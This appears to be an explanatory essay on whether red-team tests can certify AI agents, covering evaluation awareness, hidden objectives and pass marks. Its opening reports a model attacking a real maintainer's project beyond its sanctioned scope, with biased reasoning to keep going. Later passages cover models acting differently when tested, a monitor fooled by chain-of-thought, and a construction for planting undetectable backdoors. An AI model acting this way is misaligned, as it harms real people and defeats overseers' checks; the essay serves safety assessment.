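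Anthropic tested Mythos 5's stated belief by restarting the model from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model single pieces of the original evidence without the history, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

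Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present. The reason it gives is that it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. That bears more on premise 2 than on premise 4. Nothing published shows that Mythos 5 recognised the earlier tests and hid this behaviour during them. The tests may not have included a situation that brought it out, in which case even a model with no evaluation awareness would have passed.

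### Two readings of the same improvement

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the GitHub attack. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started with a summary from just before the malicious submission. The model's software writes this summary during a long task to keep track of earlier work. They added up to 16 facts to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a program simulating the internet's replies, or asked it direct questions about the situation.

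After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 facts added. With a further section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in three of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 31 per cent. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

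Interviewing a model is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work. The retailer's agent might correctly answer that it must never change a stranger's address and then change one when it can't finish a difficult order any other way.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

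Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events. Kumari reports the assessment's main comparison in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. An earlier simulation of the PyPI incident also showed a fall, from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5 to roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

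The two organisations interpret the improvement differently. Brinsa writes that Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the lower rates, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the same disagreement. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their comparison, remarked more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment. They think this may partly explain its better record, since they found that such awareness generally leads models not to attack.

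Anthropic's position has some support from its September finding that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The training, rather than awareness of being tested, could plausibly have caused the improvement. But the attack rate in a simulation would fall under either explanation, so it isn't enough to establish which is right. A better comparison would include only runs in which the models showed no sign of suspecting a test, though a model could still suspect one without writing it down. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy.

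A model that thinks its conduct is being checked tends to behave better, so a test understates the danger, but a model that thinks its situation isn't real may be more willing to attack, so a test might overstate it. In Anthropic's September simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. That is not a good reason for a developer to dismiss those failures, because Mythos 5 stated the same thing on the real internet, where it was false. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

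### Hidden objectives and undetectable backdoors

A model that always recognised tests would have a *d* of 1, and passing would be no evidence that it was safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* on this case. Behavioural evidence consists only of what a system outputs or does. A model that conceals an objective throughout the evaluation can therefore leave the same record as a model without that objective, in which case evaluators cannot use the record to tell them apart.

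Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can be enough to put bounds on bias or robustness, or to show that a capability is present, because the tester is looking for something that appears in the output. The tests are not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or never deceives. They call a safety claim fragile, though not necessarily false, if independent people can't check it under comparable conditions or if it goes further than the evidence supports.

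The argument shows that a clean red-team report doesn't prove a model has no hidden objective, but the report can still be evidence. A concealing model leaves the same record as a model with nothing to hide only if it recognises every test and never slips. If it manages this 30 per cent of the time, a clean report still gives the testers a likelihood ratio as low as 0.3. The harder problem is that the testers can't tell from the model's good behaviour whether the figure is 30 per cent or 100.

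In one setting, mathematicians have proved that an identical record is possible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir consider a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, for a customer. A bank, for example, might buy one that approves or refuses loans. The supplier wants to be able to change any decision at will. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check:

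1. The supplier trains an honest classifier, then adds a component that checks whether certain fine details of the input form a valid signature.
2. If they don't, the classifier gives its honest answer. If they do, it gives the answer the supplier wants.
3. To use the backdoor, the supplier makes tiny changes to an application so that its details carry a signature.
4. A tester who found an input on which the altered and honest classifiers disagreed would have forged a signature.

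If forging signatures is computationally infeasible, so is finding such an input by testing. Even after a billion trials, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. On this point, the proof relies only on the standard cryptographic assumption that secure signatures exist.

But the tester in this proof can only submit inputs and see answers. Someone who inspected the program might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a second result for testers who can read everything, including the trained weights. That proof covers classifiers trained with a method called random Fourier features, not large language models, and it assumes that a lattice problem also used in cryptography is hard to solve. Both results concern backdoors that a supplier plants on purpose, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces a hidden objective.

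If the retailer buys a model from a supplier it has no reason to trust, it should take the first result seriously. It can't rule out a deliberate backdoor by running a longer red-team exercise that sends the agent more messages.

### Making tests more realistic

For models that only pick up on clues, testers can try to remove the clues. The retailer could copy the structure of its real database with the names changed, and mix test conversations into ordinary traffic. If this lowered *d* from 0.3 to 0.05, a pass could shift the odds by a factor of up to 20, compared with 3.3 before. To check, the certification body could ask the model to sort test conversations from real ones. If it does no better than chance, the obvious clues have gone, but if it sorts them well, as the models in AISI's sabotage study did, the testers have more clues to remove.

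The certification body could also test a positive control, a copy of the agent trained to leak addresses except when it sees signs of a test. If the red team catches the copy only half the time, a pass by the real agent deserves correspondingly less weight. The copy may be better or worse than the real agent at spotting tests, so this gives only a rough idea of *d*.

Making a test more realistic can make it less safe. AISI's open internet connection was realistic because real attackers have one, but it put real people at risk. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it was resuming most of its work with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). These precautions are sensible, but a model might detect each restriction as a sign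 that it is being tested. A simulated internet is safer, but it has to stay convincing for tens of hours, as long as the worst run lasted.

### Evidence from inside the model

A tester who can look inside a model does not have to rely on its outward behaviour. The chain of thought that many models write while working on a problem gives only a limited view inside, because it is also an output and may be incomplete or biased. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the chain of thought after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably.

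Linear probes are meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity, which at any moment while it processes text is a long list of numbers. Researchers collect these lists for responses they know to be honest or deceptive, then find a weighted sum of the numbers that best separates the two and use it to score new responses. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with realistic concealment scenarios in which probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. This is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of honest responses, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones.

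At the lower figure, a deceptive response is about 0.05 times as likely as an honest one to go unflagged by the probe. That is much stronger evidence than the 0.3 in the earlier example, but the two ratios measure different things. If a model recognises the test and answers everything honestly, there is no deception for the probe to detect. To get below the limit set by *d*, the certifier would need a probe that detects either the recognition or the hidden objective, and would have to show that it works on models whose objectives nobody has labelled in advance.

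False alarms matter too when deception is rare. If one in 10,000 responses is deceptive, the probe would probably flag it along with about a hundred honest ones. A person would have to examine all of them and might not be able to tell which one was deceptive.

Researchers can also use activation patching, in which they copy part of the model's internal activity from one run into another and see whether the behaviour changes. This can show that a pattern of activity causes a behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Another method is to compare a model before and after a stage of training. In a blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams with tools for studying a model's internals did much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team denied access to the data. Because the teams' access differed, it is hard to tell how much the tools helped.

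Seth and Sankarapu don't think these methods are ready to replace behavioural tests. A model can represent more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in several features, and researchers have trouble separating them. The sparse autoencoder, a popular technique for separating features, has performed worse than simple probes on practical tasks in several studies. In the Mythos 5 investigation, a hard case of the kind that matters to a certifier, Anthropic's internal analyses only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might be inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state.

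They propose only to limit how much weight legal texts give to behavioural evidence and to add probes, patching and before-and-after comparisons to the voluntary testing that developers already allow. These three methods all require access to the model's internals. The retailer rents its model over the internet and sees only the replies, so it would have to get this evidence from the developer or from an evaluator to whom the developer gives access.

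## The case for and against pass marks

Suppose the March test was sound in every other respect: the attacks were strong and representative, the agent has not changed since, and it behaves the same way under test as it does with customers. The certification body still has to decide which results are good enough for a certificate. That decision depends on premise 5, which requires the score to measure harm and the pass mark to reflect acceptable risk. Anyone who doubts that people can set such a pass mark for a red-team score may want standards to forbid pass marks.

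Whether a ban makes sense depends on how certifiers and developers use the number. They can use it in at least four ways, and most objections to pass marks apply to only some of them.

| Use of a number | In the retailer's case | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark on a test score | No success in 300 attacks | The retailer gets its certificate |
| Limit on estimated risk | Fewer than one wrongful disclosure expected per year | The certifier weighs all the evidence against the limit |
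| Trigger for more safeguards | The agent looks up a stranger's record in more than 1 per cent of attacks | An employee must approve every reply that contains an address |
| Stop rule | One confirmed disclosure of a customer's address | The launch waits for a repair |

A single success blocks the certificate under both a stop rule and a pass mark of zero successes. After a clean test, the retailer can demand its certificate under the pass mark, whereas the certifier may still ask for other evidence under the stop rule.

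A pass mark also differs from a limit on estimated risk because it applies to the system's test score. That score can be a poor guide to the risk customers face if the test inputs are unlike the messages customers send.

Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark requests scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real questions. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether they do.

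### Scores that do not compare

Applying a pass mark means comparing a new score with a number someone chose, usually after looking at earlier scores. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each score measures its quantity well.

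Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two ways of attacking the model Llama 2. One method varied the settings that control how random the model's replies are, collected 392 replies to each harmful request, and picked the most promising. It succeeded on 89 per cent of the requests. The other method added a computer-generated string of characters to the request, took a single reply, and succeeded on 31 per cent. A request that works once in a hundred tries has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392, so the first method would have scored well even if its individual tries were no better than the second's. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

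They also took 160 requests from another study and put each one 50 times to a small version of Llama 2, at a very random setting and with no jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests, whereas the original study had reported 31 per cent for single tries. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, the same model could pass or fail depending on how many times the tester made each request.

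Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities clearly broke them. A model that answers such requests sensibly gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

Errors by the judge can separate two systems that are equally safe. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. If the judge counts a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures, the expected score is

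*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each correctly. For the first system, it flags 90 per cent of the harmful replies and 30 per cent of the harmless ones, so the expected score, the share of all replies flagged as harmful, is 60 per cent. For the second, it flags 76 and 16 per cent, and the expected score is 46 per cent. If systems must score below 50 per cent to pass, the second would probably be certified and the first refused. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two automatic judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

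False alarms matter more when the pass mark is strict. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, a perfectly safe agent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 attacks with no recorded failures.

A certification body can deal with much of this by giving every applicant the same requests, the same number of tries and the same settings. People can check each reply that the judge flags, and a sample of those it doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system. But a common procedure works only for similar systems. A certifier can learn little about an agent that edits a database from a pass mark set for a chatbot that answers questions.

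The objection applies to triggers as much as to pass marks, since both depend directly on a score. It is weaker against a limit on estimated risk, because the certifier can correct for the number of tries and the judge's errors before making the estimate. It hardly applies to a stop rule, because a confirmed leak of an address is still a leak however many tries it took. Chouldechova and colleagues say their argument does not apply to all red teaming, some of which serves as an "existence proof" that a system can misbehave.

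### Retesting until the system passes

Suppose an unsafe version of the agent passes the test 5 per cent of the time. If the retailer can submit it ten times, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the retailer may reword the instructions after each failure, believe that it has fixed the problem, and try again.

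A developer that trains its system on the attacks that beat it will usually improve its chances of passing faster than this, without making the system much safer against other attacks. To expose this, Kaur wants testers to report how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than familiar ones.

Certifiers can allow for retesting if they count the attempts. To keep the chance of a false pass at 5 per cent over ten attempts, each attempt must have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe system. At a harm rate of one in a hundred, that raises the number of clean trials required from 299 to 525. Kaur also proposes that developers publish the harms they will test for, the sampling method and the decision rule in advance, and that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret. If all the prompts were public, a developer could rehearse the test a hundred times before registering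 an attempt. Secret prompts still become less useful with repeated testing, since each failed attempt may reveal something about them.

Retesting undermines a limit on estimated risk less than it undermines a pass mark, provided that the certifier uses every result. If acceptable systems pass 95 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 5 per cent, nine failures followed by one pass from an unchanged system favour the view that it is unsafe by about 17 billion to one. If a pass mark applies only to the latest attempt, the nine failures don't count.

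Under a stop rule, every extra test is another chance to find a disqualifying failure, so a developer that pays for its own tests has a reason to commission as few as possible, or to hire testers who are unlikely to find anything. Similarly, if scoring above a certain level triggers a requirement to add expensive safeguards, a company has little reason to get the highest score out of its model.

### Marks that age

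A score that was hard to achieve against last year's attacks may be easy to achieve against the same attacks today, and it may be a poor guide to how a system will perform against this year's. In Franco's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 would have met a pass mark of 1 per cent against fixed disguises but failed it against an attacker that revised its requests. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), written for the UK Department for Transport, does not recommend a prescriptive approach to approving low-speed self-driving vehicles, partly because the state of the art is changing fast.

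Regulators could reply by setting the tolerable level of risk separately from the test. For example, they might fix the tolerable rate of wrongful disclosures for ten years and have the certifier write new attacks every six months. Examination boards do something similar when they set new papers each year and try to hold the standard steady. The certifier would have to run some older systems through each new test to tell whether a worse score meant a weaker agent or stronger attacks.

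A stop rule needs less upkeep. "No confirmed disclosure of a customer's address" becomes harder to satisfy as attackers improve, without anyone rewriting it.

### One bad failure in a good average

Suppose two agents each face 300 attacks. Three attacks succeed against the first, and each reveals the date of an old order. One attack succeeds against the second and exports the whole customer database. The first agent has a success rate of 1 per cent and the second 0.33 per cent, so a pass mark of 0.5 per cent would fail the first and pass the second, even though the second had the more serious breach.

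Safety researchers have had this argument about self-driving cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine cars that halve total road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, and every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The totals improve in both cases, but Koopman and Widen doubt that the public would accept either.

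An average can also hide where an improvement came from. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that has 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary cars only because every vehicle in it has automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is worse than a person would be in the same vehicle. The retailer could accidentally do the same if it installed a better output filter and a worse model together. Its overall leak rate might fall, but by less than if it had added the filter and kept the old model.

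The choice of comparison can decide the result. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A car tested mostly on the safest roads could therefore have a lower death rate than the average human driver but a higher one than humans driving on those same roads.

These examples count against relying on any single average, whether a test score or an estimate of risk, but not against using numbers at all. Koopman and Widen themselves want self-driving cars to be no more dangerous overall than comparable human drivers. They add five other criteria, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently.

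A certifier could set separate limits for each kind of harm and each group of customers, but more limits mean more chances to fail by bad luck. If twenty independent tests each wrongly fail an acceptable system 5 per cent of the time, 64 per cent of acceptable systems will fail at least one. For the worst outcomes, such as exporting the whole database, a stop rule is simpler.

### Testers who stop exploring

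A pass mark can also change what the red team does. Suppose the contract pays for 300 scored attacks. On the fortieth, a tester notices that the agent seems to obey instructions she typed into the delivery nickname field. Following this up would take two days and add at most a few successes to the score, so she moves on to the next attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues list discovering "unknown unknowns" as one of the uses of red teaming that need no measurement. A fixed scoring procedure is poorly suited to that work. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, defines testing as determining measurable characteristics by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. An expert who follows her curiosity does useful work, but nobody could repeat it exactly.

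The retailer can hire one team to run the scored attacks and another, under a separate contract, to spend two weeks looking for anything alarming, with a bonus for each confirmed discovery. The objection rests on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments, and it is strongest when one team does both jobs on a fixed budget. A stop rule encourages testers to search for disqualifying failures, but they may then ignore lesser ones that point to a deeper problem.

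### What published numbers prevent

A pass mark published in advance limits the assessor's discretion as well as setting a requirement for the applicant. If there is none, the retailer has to build its agent without knowing what result it will need, and two certifiers may treat identical agents differently. A company that is refused a certificate cannot show that the certifier made a mistake, and a regulator that wants to withdraw one has no definite standard to cite. Companies with more lawyers and a longer relationship with the assessor will tend to do better.

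Two experts on self-driving cars have made parts of this case to American policymakers. According to Fortune (2024), Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's testing centre for such vehicles, called for a national driver's test that the cars must pass before using public roads. The test would set minimum standards of skill in the kinds of traffic where the manufacturer wants to operate. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee that companies under financial pressure have a huge incentive to cut corners and hope for luck. He thought regulation would provide a "level playing field", but he asked Congress for enforceable duties rather than a pass mark. Companies would have to follow their industry's own safety standards and report their crashes.

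UL 4600, one of the standards on his list, shows how assessment can work without a number. It is an American standard for vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision, and Koopman is its main author. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, explains that the standard requires an independent assessor but not an external one. The assessor reports how far the company meets the standard without disclosing the safety argument. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". A competitor could not find out whether the assessor had been equally strict with both companies.

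A duty can be enforceable without a pass mark. The law firm BLG (2020) describes UL 4600 as "essentially a standard of care, not a test". Courts are used to deciding whether somebody took proper care, but they usually do so after an injury, which is too late to protect a customer whose violent former husband has learned her address.

Opponents of pass marks can answer that the retailer's lawyers will simply argue about what counts as an attack and how many tries to allow, rather than about whether the agent is safe. The contest between the two attacks on Llama 2 shows how much those details can matter. But a standards body can settle them once, in public, for every applicant, whereas a certifier who relies on overall judgement has to settle them again each time.

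Like a pass mark, a published stop rule listing the failures that block a launch would be predictable and apply equally to everyone. But the retailer would not know from a stop rule when it had done enough. It would know from a pass mark, or from a limit on estimated risk if the scheme also specified how to make the estimate.

### Deriving the requirement from the cost of errors

Critics often complain that thresholds are arbitrary. Kaur derives hers from the costs of the two mistakes a certifier can make. Let *L* be the cost of approving an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Approval is the better choice when

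P(unsafe, given the result) × cost of wrong approval ≤ P(acceptable, given the result) × cost of needless delay

Rearranging this, the odds that the system is unsafe must be no more than 1/*L* after the test. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be no greater than

τ = 1/(*L* × prior odds)

The value of τ in Kaur's formula for the number of trials depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a needless delay. If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, τ is 0.01. If the acceptable harm rate is half the unsafe rate, the certifier then needs 915 clean trials for an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, 9,204 for 0.1 per cent and 92,097 for 0.01 per cent.

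The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of *L*. Raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 adds about 457 trials at the 1 per cent rate, whereas a harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials. An insurer and a customer who disagree tenfold about the cost of a leak may therefore want tests of similar size.

They may disagree more about the prior odds. A certifier needs 478 clean trials if it thinks one agent in ten is unsafe, and 1,351 if it thinks nine in ten are. If the prior odds are below 1/*L*, then τ is greater than 1 and the formula requires no test. Developers have an interest in arguing that their systems start out safe, so private negotiation over the prior can again influence the number of trials required. A scheme can prevent that by setting the prior publicly for a whole class of systems. Kaur wants developers to report *L* and the prior odds beside each result, which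 would let readers who prefer other values redo the calculation.

Kaur keeps *L* at 100 as the harm becomes rarer. That seems too strict for leaked addresses, because an agent that leaks a tenth as often does roughly a tenth of the damage. If *L* falls from 100 to 10 as the unsafe rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the test requires 4,602 clean trials instead of 9,204. *L* should stay high for a harm such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands, because even a very low rate may be intolerable.

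A certifier should not adopt 915 clean trials as a pass mark, though. Kaur calculates how much a clean result would prove, but not how often an acceptable system would produce one. An agent with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5 per cent has only about a 1 per cent chance of completing 915 trials without a failure, so the mark would exclude nearly all such agents even though they deserve a certificate.

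The same rule can allow some failures in a longer test. In 3,100 trials, up to 15 failures gives a likelihood ratio below 0.01, and an acceptable agent would stay within that limit about half the time. For such an agent to pass about 94 per cent of the time, the certifier would need some 7,500 trials and have to allow up to 47 failures. That pass mark is defensible for frequent, minor harms, but few people would accept it for the release of home addresses, because they would reject the assumption that a failure rate of 0.5 per cent is acceptable.

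Kaur's rule is therefore best understood as a limit on estimated risk. With *L* at 100, the rule allows approval only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 1 per cent. The certifier can turn this limit into a pass mark only after specifying the test, the two harm rates and the prior.

### What UL 4600 leaves out

UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes the standard, states that the standard does not "define pass/fail criteria for safety" or set acceptable levels of risk.

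Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2020) sets criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, and requires certain items, such as a log of hazards. An assessor can therefore reject a safety case that ignores an important hazard, but the standard sets no maximum crash rate for a vehicle to meet.

Koopman's reasons mostly concern the state of the technology. When the standard came out, he said in a press release from Underwriters Laboratories (2020) that arguing from a safety case gives developers flexibility and avoids "overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". According to Mobility Engineering, the industry had not settled on one design or one way of testing, so the standard left companies free to choose their sensors, computers and software. In Koopman's words, "We're standardizing the safety case", rather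 than the product. A principal contributor, writing in the guide, expected updates every year or two. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* reports that by its third edition the standard included examples for self-driving lorries.

These reasons apply at least as well to AI agents, whose designs change faster than those of cars. But they are reasons to delay setting a number, and they weaken as an industry agrees on how to test. Koopman also told Mobility Engineering that an acceptably safe vehicle has a loss rate acceptably low but not zero. Somebody still has to decide how low that is. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, says that "Safe Enough is not a single number" and calls the question of who decides, and on what data, the most important ethical issue.

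### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published the twelve criteria it uses to approve each new release of its driving system, in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). Favarò and colleagues say approval is much more nuanced than a pass or a fail, but the process uses numbers in all four of the ways a certifier might.

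Waymo puts its system through groups of simulated conflicts with other road users, each with its own pass mark, and compares it with a model of human behaviour, such as a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. It also estimates risk by predicting collisions per million miles at each level of severity and comparing them with an adjusted human benchmark. A hazard that still poses more than a "very low" risk after engineers have dealt with it triggers a requirement to track it and resolve it by a deadline. A single event has blocked a whole deployment in the past, although Favarò and colleagues say that failing one indicator seldom decides whether a deployment goes ahead.

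The company does not add these results into one score, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet combine such different risks numerically. Instead, senior staff weigh the results together. They can also approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on total mileage, fewer miles in a city where the weather is less familiar, or a gradual rollout across the fleet. The retailer could similarly launch its agent to one customer in a hundred and watch what happens.

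Waymo sets its targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to move them after a disappointing result. But Waymo also runs the tests and approves the release, and the paper doesn't state the targets, so an outsider can't tell from it how demanding they are. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks once they have worked out which measures to use.

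### Leaving a mark out and forbidding one

NIST's outline, which covers AI testing in general, neither sets a pass mark nor rules one out. NIST expects the eventual standard to avoid detailed prescriptions because the field is developing too fast. The outline also warns that results are valid only for a time, that many will be probabilities, and that evaluators cannot turn every requirement into a testable criterion. But it defines evaluation as determining whether, or how far, a system meets or exceeds a set of criteria, and those criteria could include a number.

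The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on more specific documents. They registered a project on red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, in April 2025. It covers definitions, attack methods, planning, reporting and how to fit red teaming into a system's life cycle. A companion project, TS 42119-8, covers the quality and safety of systems that generate text, and ISO/IEC say it will include methods for interpreting results. Neither scope statement mentions pass marks, so it is unclear whether the finished documents will require them.

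UL 4600 doesn't forbid pass marks, though people sometimes cite it in arguments against them. A manufacturer can put a maximum crash rate in its own safety case, and a government can require one by law. HORIBA MIRA went further and advised a transport department against prescriptive approval, but that advice wasn't a prohibition either.

A standards body that wanted to prohibit pass marks would have to word the rule carefully. A ban on all numerical thresholds would also rule out the retailer's limit of one wrongful disclosure a year and the rule that a single confirmed leak stops the launch. The objections to pass marks support a narrower clause that forbids issuing a certificate on a test score alone. The certifier could still publish a minimum score and turn away agents that fell short of it, but it would have to examine the remaining agents further before certifying them.

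## What current laws and certificates make of a passed test

Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing a pass mark by giving a passed test little legal effect. In principle, a good result could inform the retailer's customers and regulators, permit the launch, protect the retailer from lawsuits, or win it business and cheaper insurance. The main American and European rules in place by October 2026 treat results mostly as information. California's legislature considered offering protection from lawsuits but dropped the idea. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wants a pass to become a condition of release.

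| Regime | What the assessor examines | What a good result gives the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The most capable general-purpose models | A record that helps to show compliance |
| US cyber-testing framework, August 2026 (voluntary) | A model's hacking ability | No request for early government access |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 (voluntary) | A company's safety practices | Information, if the company publishes it |
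| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The risks of a system, or a company's controls for complying with state law | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 (not law) | Frontier models and their safeguards | Permission to deploy in the United States |

### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. The Act sets no passing score, and no authority certifies the model afterwards. A clean red-team report helps a provider show that it did the testing, but the provider must still deal with risks found in other ways.

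The European Commission gained new powers under the Act in August 2026, according to Al Jadeed's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بكوارث أمنية كبرى.. وتحذير من العامين المقبلين!*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in October that companies did not seem to be giving testing enough time and resources. She said the EU had asked all the major AI companies about their safety and security measures. If she is right that testing gets too little time, the Commission will learn little from a report of no problems unless it also asks how long the testers had and what they could see.

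A Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply with the Act. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the Code requires providers to get an independent assessment in some situations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the Act only recommends outside evaluators. Both can be true because the Code binds only the companies that sign it.

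Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments call for with the evidence outsiders can get. They ranked access on a five-step scale that starts with seeing only a model's outputs, then adds documents, partial access to its internals, and full access. For each instrument, they compared the access needed to check its claims with the access independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. In all seven of their main cases, evaluators lacked the access to check at least one kind of claim. They thought structured access could provide enough access for Article 55, but that California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, would require kinds of access that evaluators don't yet have.

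The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement of what access is normal and left out special arrangements. The ratings also cover only whether an outsider could verify a claim, but a company may comply with a law by documenting its own work even if no outsider can check it. Article 14 of the AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing certain systems be able to "correctly interpret" the output, but it does not specify how accurate an explanation has to be. Seth and Sankarapu object that a developer could satisfy this with a picture highlighting the parts of an input that seemed to matter, even if the picture shows little about how the model reached its answer.

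Singapore's AI Verify did best in the comparison. It turns general principles into specific tests and questionnaires, so a good result can help a buyer who wants to know about bias, but not one who is worried about hidden objectives.

### America's secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In it, he asked for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House met the order's August deadline for completing a testing framework. Developers can decline to take part.

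In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu explains what happens to developers that accept. The government measures a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark. If the model crosses a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

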